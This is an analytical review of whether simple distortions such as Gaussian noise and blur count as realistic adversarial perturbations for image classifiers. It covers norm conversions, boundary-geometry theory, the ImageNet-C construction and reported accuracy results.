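# Gaussian noise and other simple distortions as adversarial perturbations: misclassification, realism and benchmark validity

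## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "dolphin". Nearly all classifiers are neural networks, which learn the labels from large collections of photographs. Researchers most often test them on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs with 1,000 classes in its usual form, and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one of the 2013 examples, in which a network labels a dog as an ostrich.

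An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses to make a model misclassify a picture without changing the label a person would consider correct. Classifiers also err on unaltered pictures that are grainy, out of focus or too dark. Engineers imitate these defects with simple distortions, which are changes that follow a short, generic rule with few settings.

In *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, a 2024 paper from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues use simple distortions as adversarial perturbations. Their program uses the classifier's scores to choose small patches of a photograph, adds noise or blur to them, and continues until the classifier makes a mistake or the distortion reaches a set level. According to the abstract, the method uses "simple distortions like Gaussian noise without introducing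 unnatural artifacts or color bleeds", and its total distortion is competitive with that of leading techniques. They offer the resulting pictures as a benchmark, a standard test set for comparing classifiers, and suggest using it for audits.

That is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

Researchers can test for misclassification by adding the distortion, counting the wrong labels and measuring how large the change was. Sarkar and colleagues did this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

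Realism concerns how the pictures look, so counting errors or measuring the size of the perturbations cannot settle it. The authors support their claim of realism with example pictures and repeat it among the paper's limitations, where they write that their distortions do not produce unnatural artifacts.

A benchmark needs to be valid, though Sarkar and colleagues do not use that word. It is valid to the extent that users can learn what they want to know from its scores, such as how often a classifier will fail on images from a particular car's cameras. Sarkar and colleagues argue for their benchmark mainly on the grounds that it is difficult, since classifiers score lower on their pictures than on an established set of randomly distorted ones. Difficulty is weak evidence of validity, because a test can become harder by becoming less like the conditions its users care about.

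### Measuring a perturbation

A classifier receives a 224 × 224-pixel colour picture as a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. On the scale that most of the papers use, 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. In this report, x is the list, the perturbation δ is the list of changes to x, and y is the correct label. The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring one. A perturbation succeeds if the classifier returns something other than y for x + δ.

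Two measures of the size of δ matter most. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A norm-bounded attack may change a picture in any way that keeps the norm of the change under a fixed limit. In the formal statement that Akhtar and colleagues give, the attacker seeks a δ that changes the label subject to ‖δ‖ < η, with η set in advance. The formula does not mention a human observer, but *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) states that the bound is meant to quantify whether a person would notice the attack. Akhtar and colleagues also give a broader definition, in which the altered picture must belong to the set of pictures that people perceive as clean or accept as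 deserving the original label. This is closer to what everyone means by an adversarial example, but nobody can compute whether a picture belongs to that set, so attackers use the norm.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes will raise its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of a web service would. These are either the scores for all classes or just the final label. Each request for an output is called a query. Services usually charge per query, so researchers rank black-box attacks partly by how few queries they need. Sarkar and colleagues' attack is black-box and uses the scores.

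### Four simple distortions

The Hewlett Packard Enterprise group uses four distortions. In each formula, x′ is the distorted picture, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value:

x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + nᵢ), with each nᵢ from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma).

Gaussian noise makes an image look grainy. Some papers state the variance σ² instead of the standard deviation σ, which is easy to miss. *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) sets its "noise level" to 0.005, and a table caption explains that this is a variance. σ is therefore about 0.07, roughly fourteen times the value a reader would get by taking 0.005 as σ.

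Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

x′(u, v) = Σ w(a, b) · x(u + a, v + b), with weights w(a, b) proportional to exp(−(a² + b²) / 2s²) and adding up to 1.

The setting s is also a standard deviation, but it is a distance in pixels and is unrelated to the sigma of the noise.

A brightness change adds the same constant b to every value: x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + b).

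Dead pixels imitate failed sensor elements. Each pixel drops to 0 in all three colour channels with probability p and otherwise keeps its value.

In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) call all four distortions naturally occurring. Their preferred settings are s = 1 for blur, b = −0.1 for brightness, and half the pixels of a patch for dead pixels. The program applies the distortions to patches, not to the whole picture.

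### From sigma to L2 norm

Papers on random noise usually report sigma, and papers on attacks usually report a norm. For Gaussian noise the conversion is simple. Each squared change averages σ², so the sum over d values averages dσ², and the L2 norm comes out close to σ√d. With 150,528 values the square root is about 388, so

‖δ‖₂ ≈ 388 σ.

The L2 norm varies by only about 0.2% from one random draw to the next because so many independent values enter the sum. Noise of sigma 0.01 has an L2 norm of about 3.9. According to Sarkar and colleagues, rival black-box attacks usually limit the L2 norm to 5, which corresponds to sigma 0.013, or a typical change of about 3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image. Their own attack with Gaussian noise had an average L2 norm of 2.48 and a maximum of 4.74. The largest of 150,528 normal draws lies about 4.5 sigma from zero, so noise of sigma 0.01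 has an L-infinity norm near 0.045, just under the limit of 0.05 that several rival attacks use.

The factor of 388 holds for only one picture size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and a factor of about 55, so an L2 norm of 5 there means a sigma of 0.09, which is coarse grain. Clipping removes part of any strong noise, so at high sigma the true norm is lower than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that the noise covers the whole picture. If it covers only a fraction f of the values, the norm shrinks to 388σ√f. Noise of sigma 0.07 over the whole picture has a norm of 27, far over the limit, while the same noise on one value in thirty has a norm of about 5. Faint grain everywhere can therefore have the same L2 norm as scattered specks five times as strong, though the two may not look alike.

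The other distortions differ widely in how quickly they reach the L2 limit of 5. Changing the brightness of the whole picture by 0.1 gives a norm of about 39, nearly eight times the limit, although a photographer can make that change with a single slider. In a mid-grey area, 33 dead pixels out of the picture's 50,176 are enough to reach the limit. The norm of a blur depends on the picture, because blurring changes a clear sky very little and a hedge a great deal.

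### Imperceptible is one thing, natural another

Writers on this subject slide easily between "nobody would notice this change" and "this change could have happened by itself". Neither implies the other.

A change can be imperceptible without being natural. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, describe a white-box method that moves every value by exactly the same amount ε, up or down:

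x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where J measures the model's error and ∇J gives the direction in which each value must move to increase it. With ε at only 2 steps out of 255, the method roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a well-known classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Up to 16 steps, in the authors' judgement, people perceive the change as slight noise if they perceive it at all. Yet no lens or sensor would produce that pattern of ups and downs except by an absurd coincidence, since it comes from the parameters of one particular network. On a 224 × 224 picture the 2-step change has an L2 norm of about 3, the same as Gaussian noise of sigma 0.008.

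A change can also be natural without being imperceptible. ImageNet-C is a test set that applies random distortions, including Gaussian noise, to ImageNet pictures at five severities. Sarkar and colleagues measured a mean L2 norm of 99.3 for the Gaussian noise at the top severity, which converts to a sigma of at least 0.26. Anyone would see this noise, and it would be familiar to people who have taken photographs in near darkness, even if real sensor noise does not follow the formula exactly.

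The distinction matters for the 2024 claim because the paper includes both kinds of image. The attack that stops at the first error keeps the L2 norm of its noise under 4.74. In the benchmark's noisy ImageNet images at top severity, the mean norm is 58.8, about twelve times that limit. The group's 2023 description of its noise as "barely perceptible" may well fit the attack, but it can't show that the benchmark is realistic, because realism there has to mean that the visible damage looks natural.

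### Artifacts and colour bleeding

An artifact is a visible structure that the perturbation adds and that neither the scene nor an ordinary camera would produce. *Patch Attack*, which pastes textured patches onto a photograph, leaves obvious artifacts; *Back in Black* (2021), an independent comparison of black-box attacks, calls the result perceivable to the human eye. Uniform grain over a whole photograph is not an artifact in this sense, because cameras produce it, but a small area of grain in an otherwise clean sky arguably is. Using Gaussian noise therefore does not guarantee a picture free of artifacts, because it also matters where the noise is added.

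Colour bleeding is an established term in image processing for colour that spreads across the edge of an object. When software colours a black-and-white photograph, for example, the green of a tree can run into the wall behind it. Bleeding also happens in compressed pictures, because common formats store colour more coarsely than brightness, so the red of a sign can leak into the pixels around it.

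Sarkar and colleagues seem to use "color bleeds" more loosely, for false colours laid over an image, whether or not they cross an edge. Their 2024 abstract uses the phrase once, without defining it, and the body of the paper does not use it. The most likely clue to its meaning is a comparison in the group's 2023 papers with *Square Attack*, a norm-bounded method that adds squares of changed colour at random positions. There they object to "unnatural colors of red and green all over the cougar" in the *Square Attack* picture. The distortions are nearly equal in size, with an L2 norm of 5 for *Square Attack* and 4.87 for their own method, so size does not explain the difference they see. However, they exaggerated the distortions in the figure to make them visible, so it is poor evidence of what a viewer would notice in the actual pictures.

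Gaussian noise can also produce false colours. Adding independent random numbers to red, green and blue turns a grey pixel slightly pink or green and makes the grain coloured, whereas adding the same number to all three makes the grain grey. The formula in the 2023 paper describes a mask of n × n values but does not specify which method the paper used.

### Random and searched distortions

A random distortion is one that somebody applies without consulting the model under test. For a searched distortion, somebody (or some program) consults the model in order to select the place, the strength or the random draw. The formula can be identical:

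- Random: draw one mask of Gaussian noise with sigma 0.01, add it to the photograph, record the label.
- Searched: draw 1,000 such masks, query the model about each, keep one that makes it err.

Suppose that one mask in a thousand changes the label of a given photograph. The random test then finds an error 0.1% of the time. The search, which tries 1,000 masks, succeeds 63% of the time, because the chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Every mask has an L2 norm of about 3.9, and a viewer could not tell a successful mask from the rest. The claim "Gaussian noise of norm 3.9 fools the classifier" could therefore refer to either result, although the two success rates differ by a factor of more than 600.

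*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, makes a similar distinction. It defines corruption robustness as average-case performance, meaning the probability of a correct label averaged over distortions that approximate those found in the world. Adversarial robustness is worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier. Searched Gaussian noise does not fit neatly into either category, because the noise is generated by a generic rule but selected for its effect on the classifier. A search that also chooses the patches, as that of Sarkar and colleagues does, can find errors that whole-image noise of the same norm would almost never cause.

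The victim model is the model that a search uses to find a distortion. Because the distortion is chosen to work against the victim, the victim's errors on the finished pictures add little new information. Transfer, the success of the same pictures against a model that the search did not use, is more informative. A random distortion has no victim, so it is the fairer basis for comparing several models, though it may miss rare failures that a search would find.

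The weaker plain noise is at causing errors, the more the search for a perturbation has to contribute. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Szegedy's group, note that classifiers err far more often on computed perturbations than on random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

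## Theory: how random noise and worst-case perturbations are related

Random noise is a weak attack because nearly all of it fails to move the picture toward the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible pictures where the label changes. An attacker who computes a perturbation moves the picture along the shortest path to that surface. Gaussian noise spreads its norm about evenly over d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of values in the picture, and only one of those directions is the shortest path.

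*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) compares random noise and worst-case perturbations by their effect on the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error. A small step in the worst direction raises the loss in proportion to the length of the step. Gaussian noise is as likely to push the loss down as up, so this first-order effect averages to zero. For small perturbations, the remaining average effect is much smaller than that of a worst-case step, because it is proportional to the noise variance σ². It also depends on how sharply the loss curves.

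### The flat-boundary formula

A stronger assumption gives the error rate itself. Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the picture, so that r is the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Let w be the direction of the shortest path, written as a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. Noise n causes an error when it carries the picture further than r in that direction, which means when

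w·n = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_d n_d > r.

A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal. Its mean here is 0 and its variance is σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²) = σ². The probability of an error is therefore

μ = Φ(−r/σ), or, solved for the distance, r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. The minus sign makes r positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

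The number of values, d, does not appear in the formula. It matters only when the distance to the boundary is compared with the norm of the noise, which is about σ√d. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, typical noise of this strength has a norm of 0.17, so the boundary is further away than the noise usually reaches. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the norm of the noise is 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

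Noise causes an error in 16% of draws when σ equals r, since Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The norm of the noise is then √d times that of the computed perturbation, a factor of 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

Even when r is small, the perturbation is adversarial only if the correct label stays the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers the case where the classifier's boundary and the true boundary are both flat. Adversarial examples then exist if the picture is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. Otherwise, they can still exist if the two boundaries meet at a large angle.

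### Curved boundaries and the square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how curved a neural network's decision boundary can be before the relation between random and worst-case perturbations no longer holds. They move a picture forwards or backwards along a random direction until its label changes. For a flat boundary, they prove that this distance is, with high probability, of the order of √d · r, where d is the input dimension and r is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The constants are loose for a single direction, because a random line can run nearly parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away.

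They also prove a more general result. Pick m random directions and let the attacker search freely among all mixtures of them. The smallest perturbation that succeeds then has a norm of about

√(d/m) · r.

With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an ordinary worst-case attack. Because of the square root, an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as large as the worst-case one, and a perturbation that size may still be invisible.

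For curved boundaries, the proof requires a limit on curvature, which Fawzi and colleagues measure by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. At the worst point of the boundary, the ball's radius must be at least 5d/m times r, and more when m is small. When m is a thousandth of d, the radius must be at least 5,000 times r. For plain random noise, where m = 1, it must be more than 750,000 times r on a 224 × 224 picture. This condition is sufficient, so the square-root rule may still hold when the condition is not met, but the proof provides little assurance that the rule holds for real networks under plain random noise.

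Fawzi and colleagues partly filled this gap by measuring the smallest perturbations for four networks, two trained on small images and two on ImageNet, with 1,000 random samples per network. For every network and every m they tried, from d down to d/100, the average norm of these perturbations was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The boundaries also looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except at the junctions where three classes meet. The curvature estimated from one set of slices met the condition for m around d/1000, though a slice can miss bends in other directions.

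*Persistent Classification* (2024) argues for a more crooked boundary. In its experiments, adversarial examples changed label under much weaker random noise than natural pictures did. The paper takes this as strong evidence that adversarial examples sit inside cones or other sharply curved regions. The instability alone is not very convincing, because it would also happen with a flat boundary. If an attack has pushed a picture just across a flat boundary, noise moves it back about half the time. The paper also found that the most common label around an adversarial example was often a third class, neither the original nor the attacker's, which is harder to reconcile with a single flat boundary.

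### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford and colleagues use the flat-boundary formula in reverse, calculating from a network's measured error rate under noise how close its nearest error should be. If attackers find errors at about that distance, the error rate in noise is enough to explain adversarial examples.

For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that takes many small steps to raise the loss while staying within a norm limit. The models included ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, versions trained on noisy pictures, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, meaning one trained on attacked pictures. Most points lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with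 errors farther away than predicted.

An ordinary network mislabelled about 1.7% of the copies of one CIFAR-10 image with added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05. For that error rate, the formula gives a distance to the nearest error of 0.05 × 2.12, or about 0.11, and PGD found an error at 0.12. The noise has a norm of 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8, so testing with it gave a good estimate of the size of a perturbation more than twenty times smaller.

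The fit is not always this good. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the boundary with that class is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting the class succeeded at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the attack succeeded at a distance of only 0.024, with the label "indri", a lemur.

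So far everything depends on a roughly flat boundary. The second argument in the same paper needs no assumption about the classifier at all. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s about how much of a normal distribution lies near a given set. Let the set be all the pictures that the network mislabels, and let μ, below one half, be the probability that a noisy copy of some photograph falls into it. The theorem implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

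−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. This is the same expression as before, because a set with a flat boundary is the extreme case. Of all the error sets with a given μ, it is the one that keeps the noisy copies furthest from trouble. If the errors are scattered in any other shape, more of the noisy copies have one close by.

The guarantee applies to the noisy copies, and the clean picture is very different from a typical copy. For example, a classifier might mislabel a CIFAR-10 picture only when the change to it has an L2 norm above 2.85. At σ = 0.05 the norms of the noise cluster around 2.77, so about 1.7% of the copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is less than 0.08 from an error, which is within the guarantee of 0.11, while the clean picture is 2.85 from one. The theorem does not rule out such a classifier, so the claim that errors in noise imply errors near the clean picture rests on the flatness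 that the experiments found.

The guarantee is also only an upper limit on the distance, so errors may be much closer. To check this, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, ran PGD from every copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five models this median was close to the limit, so these networks were nearly as robust around noisy pictures as their error rates allow.

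*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews a wider family of such proofs. They apply to any "concentrated" distribution, which roughly means that most of the distribution lies close to any region of moderate probability. If a classifier errs somewhere in such a distribution, then in high dimensions small changes are enough to turn most of its correctly classified inputs into errors. Ford and colleagues point out that the proofs usually concern toy distributions because it is difficult to show that photographs are concentrated in this way. They chose Gaussian noise around a real photograph because its distribution is known exactly.

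The link between the two kinds of robustness has at least one clear exception. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in white on black, a network can resist small changes by rounding every pixel value to black or white. An adversarially trained MNIST network that appears to use this method performs worse under Gaussian noise than an ordinary one. Its adversarial robustness comes from a strongly non-linear step, which violates the assumption behind the formula.

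### What repeated draws add

With enough draws, a search is likely to find an error even when the error rate per draw is low, as in the earlier example of 1,000 masks. At an error rate of 1.7% per draw, it has about an 82% chance of finding an error within 100 independent draws and about a 50% chance within 40.

How far this can go depends on r/σ. For a flat boundary and σ = 0.05:

| Distance r to the boundary | Error rate per draw | Draws for an even chance of an error |
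|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 4 |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 30 |
| 0.15 | 0.13% | about 510 |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | about 22,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.00003% | about 2.4 million |
| 0.50 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 9 × 10²² |

Repetition is very effective up to about 3σ and nearly useless beyond 5σ. The norm also stays at 2.8, even if a perturbation of norm 0.12 would have been enough.

An attacker can do better by combining draws. For the picture with the error rate of 1.7%, Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of the noisy copies that the network got wrong. The noise in these copies shares a component towards the boundary, while its other components are random and mostly cancel. The network still mislabelled the average, which lay only 0.33 from the clean picture. The result of Fawzi and colleagues indicates how large the gain can be. The best of 1,000 draws typically moves a picture about 3.2σ towards a flat boundary,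 while the best mixture of those draws, scaled to the same norm, moves it about √1,000 times σ, or 32σ. Some attacks exploit this by adjusting the Gaussian distribution from which they draw.

Choosing where to add the noise also helps, which is relevant to the patch-by-patch method of Sarkar and colleagues. Their average L2 norm of 2.48, spread over a whole 224 × 224 picture, would mean a σ of 0.0064. A thousand draws of such noise would have at least an even chance of crossing a flat boundary only if it lay within about 0.02 of the picture. But the direction w need not be spread evenly over the picture. If a patch holds 1% of the values and 25% of the sum of the squares of w, noise confined to that patch moves √(0.25/0.01) = 5 times as far towards the boundary as noise of the same norm spread over the whole picture.

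### What random sampling misses

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that a classifier can pass almost any test with random noise and still be vulnerable to tiny computed perturbations, so noise is an inefficient way to detect the weakness. This appears to contradict the conclusion of Ford and colleagues.

In the simplest model that Sutton and colleagues study, the inputs of each class fill a ball of radius 1. The two centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a ball lie very close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so their distance from the boundary is about ε. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 values. In that many dimensions, with ε = 0.05 and the points spread uniformly, their bounds imply that a perturbation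 of norm 0.06 can change the label of more than 99.99% of the points. A random perturbation of norm 2.5, about forty times larger, changes the label with a probability of at most two in a billion.

The margin ε hides the weakness. In a similar model with ε set to zero, random perturbations often caused errors, and the error rate hardly changed with the number of dimensions.

Both groups describe the same geometry but mostly disagree about what to hold fixed. Sutton and colleagues fix the norm of the noise as the dimension d grows, so the change to each value shrinks. In their model, a norm of 2.5 spread over 196,608 values gives a σ of 0.0056, and the margin r of 0.05 is about nine times that. Ford and colleagues fix σ, so the norm grows with √d, and they mostly worked with images where r/σ is around 2.

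The last row of the table shows how both can be right about the same network. At σ = 0.05, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.5 gives an error rate of Φ(−10), which is far too low to detect by sampling. Yet a perturbation of norm 0.5 changes a typical pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 2 steps out of 255. Frequent errors in noise are therefore good evidence that small adversarial perturbations exist, but finding no errors is only weak evidence against them. If 2,000 draws at σ = 0.05 produce no error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.15%, which only rules out a flat boundary closer than a distance of about 0.15.

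Testing with stronger noise can rule out errors farther from an image, but only within a limited distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that, for flat decision boundaries on ImageNet, the error rate under severe noise (σ = 0.6) would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away in L2 distance. Black-box attacks commonly use an L2 limit of 5, so no feasible noise test could certify a classifier against them.

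Sutton and colleagues tested their argument on CIFAR-10, which they split into 45 two-class problems with one small network for each. In every problem, a gradient attack succeeded on roughly 70% or more of the correctly classified pictures. For each picture where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, with norms 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the attack. The share of these pictures misclassified under at least one random perturbation was at most 0.3% in any problem at equal norm and at most 1.5% at twice the norm. It was usually below 5% at five times the norm, and ranged from 4% to 59% at ten times, depending on the problem.

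The paper treats even the last figures as a sign of how stable the networks seem, but they are much higher than a flat boundary would produce. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with ten times the norm of the smallest perturbation has r/σ = 5.5, so if the boundary were flat, 2,000 draws should find an error on about one picture in 30,000. The boundaries may bend towards the pictures. Alternatively, the attack may have overestimated r, since it searched along a single direction from each picture in steps of 0.05. If the nearest errors were really at about half the estimated distance, errors at ten times the norm would be unsurprising.

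### Errors on and off the data manifold

The geometric analysis so far treats all errors alike, whether or not the image could occur naturally. Many researchers suppose that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface in the space of all images, called the data manifold, and that adversarial perturbations work by moving images off it. Nobody can check this for photographs, because nobody knows where the manifold is.

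*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) uses a task in which a classifier decides whether a curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of parameters on a 60 × 60 pixel grid and computes the right answer for any setting of those parameters. To stay on the manifold, an attacker changes only the parameters, and the program draws the new image from them.

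A standard network trained on 66 million curves reached an accuracy of 98.75%. An attack on the pixels with an L2 norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The most effective attack on the curves' parameters reduced it only to 94.8%. The errors that remained on the manifold tended to be close to the point where the correct answer changes, for example where two strands of the curve almost touch, and a person would find many of them ambiguous.

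Kindermans and Staats then widened the manifold by training a network on curves with added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08). This noise has a norm of 4.8, so a perturbation of 0.15 lies well inside the region the network has learned. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves. PGD was still much more effective than random noise of equal norm, as expected from the flat-boundary formula.

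Training with noise has improved robustness much less in networks that classify photographs. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement in adversarial robustness. Sutton and colleagues found little change in the share of photographs vulnerable to attack, and a large loss of accuracy when the training noise was strong. Kindermans and Staats expect the gap to persist because their own training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's and had no doubtful labels, and because the volume that a network must learn around the manifold grows quickly with the number of pixels. When they doubled both the image resolution and the attack norm, their noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%.

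Their result gives some support to the idea that errors on natural-looking pictures differ in kind from errors on arbitrary ones, but it does not settle which group pictures with simple distortions belong to. Gaussian noise was off the manifold of clean curves until the researchers added it to the training data. They note that different lenses already corrupt photographs in different ways and that compression adds artifacts, so it is very hard to decide whether an altered photograph is still on the manifold.

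## Tests with random noise, blur and other distortions

If decision boundaries are roughly flat, random noise has to be many times larger than a computed perturbation before it causes frequent errors. To measure how large it has to be in practice, researchers distort a whole test set at strengths they fix in advance, show the model each picture once and count the wrong answers. Such tests are common because they don't require access to the model's parameters or a search for a perturbation that causes an error.

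### Early tests, 2013 to 2019

The first papers on adversarial examples used random noise mainly to show how much more harm a smaller, computed perturbation did. Other researchers studied noise and blur because cameras produce them. Dodge and Karam's *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) is one of the early studies that found networks lost accuracy on noisy or blurred pictures.

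In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added noise to images sent to a commercial service that labelled pictures, gave each label a confidence score, detected faces and read text. They mostly used impulse noise, which changes each colour value with probability p, setting it to 0 or full brightness with equal probability. They started at p = 5% and raised it in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels.

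"Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust to Noise" reports that it took 14.25% impulse noise on average to make the API mislabel 100 ImageNet pictures, and 35% was always enough. A teapot was labelled "Biology" at 10% noise, and an aeroplane "Bird" at 20%. In tests on 40 portraits, the API stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8%. The paper reports similar results for Gaussian noise but doesn't give its standard deviation.

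They note that a person could still recognise the objects, but the noise was heavy. On a 224 × 224 picture, 14.25% impulse noise has an L2 norm of at least about 73, because an impulse changes even a mid-grey value by 0.5. That is about fifteen times the limit of 5 that black-box attacks commonly use.

Hosseini and colleagues drew the noise at random but chose its strength for each picture by querying the service. This was a crude search for an effective distortion, with seven steps between 5% and 35%. Their result is a threshold for each picture, which can't be compared with an error rate at a fixed strength.

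The definition of success also matters. For a photograph of a gazelle, 10% noise replaced the labels "Mammal" and "Gazelle" with "Ecosystem", "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". Some of these may well have been accurate, so the service failed to label the animal but did not necessarily return false labels. Passing the noisy picture through a filter that removes impulse noise restored nearly all the original labels, with almost the same scores. The picture still contained the information needed for those labels, and Google could have recovered it without retraining anything.

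These numbers, including the 14.25% figure, apply to the service as it was on 7 April 2017 and may not hold for the current one. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) reported that the service had become more robust to perturbations but still mislabelled rotated pictures. Here too, correcting the picture before sending it restored most of the labels.

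### The construction of ImageNet-C

Tests like these were hard to compare, because each group chose its own pictures, distortions and strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed all three in 2019 when they published ImageNet-C. They took the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet and made 75 distorted copies of the set, one for each of fifteen distortions at five severities. The distortions fall into four groups:

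- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the grain that appears when few photons reach a sensor) and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: low contrast, elastic warping, coarse pixels and JPEG compression.

Developers are supposed to test on these distortions without having trained on them. Otherwise the score would reflect familiarity with fifteen particular formulas.

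The published ImageNet-C code sets sigma for Gaussian noise to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. The conversion ‖δ‖₂ ≈ 388σ gives L2 norms of about 31, 47, 70, 101 and 147 before clipping. Clipping probably accounts for most of the gap between 147 and the mean of 99.3 that Sarkar and colleagues measured. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has an L2 norm six times the usual limit for a black-box attack.

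The benchmark's error measure compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a model gets wrong for distortion c at severity s. The corruption error for that distortion is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) for the model ÷ Σₛ E(s, c) for AlexNet,

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the fifteen distortions, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest distortions from dominating the average. However, E(s, c) includes pictures that the model would have got wrong anyway. A model can therefore improve its mCE just by becoming more accurate on clean pictures, and for this reason Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version that first subtracts the errors on clean pictures. Researchers have raised other objections to ImageNet-C as a measure of robustness, which bear on its validity more than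 on its construction.

### Noise, blur and brightness on one classifier

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, give a full set of recent scores for DeiT-S. This is a small vision transformer, a type of network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on the ImageNet-C pictures of the same classes. On clean pictures it was right 80.9% of the time. Its accuracy on a selection of the distortions, in per cent, was:

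| Distortion | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 69.1 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 16.1 |
| Defocus blur | 63.5 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 |
| Zoom blur | 63.0 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Low contrast | 72.3 | 69.0 | 62.7 | 44.4 | 19.5 |
| Brightness | 78.8 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 65.5 |
| Average of all fifteen | 71.0 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 48.3 | 37.4 |

Whether noise or blur harms a classifier more depends on the severity of the distortion. At severity 1, Gaussian noise is one of the milder distortions and lowers accuracy by less than 7 points, while defocus and zoom blur each lower it by over 17. At severity 5, the three kinds of noise are the most harmful distortions, with accuracies between 15.8% and 18.4%, and zoom blur is among the milder ones.

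Brightness changes do little harm at every severity, and their L2 norm doesn't predict this. The severity 1 change of 0.1 has a larger L2 norm than the mildest Gaussian noise, but it lowers the network's accuracy by only 2 points.

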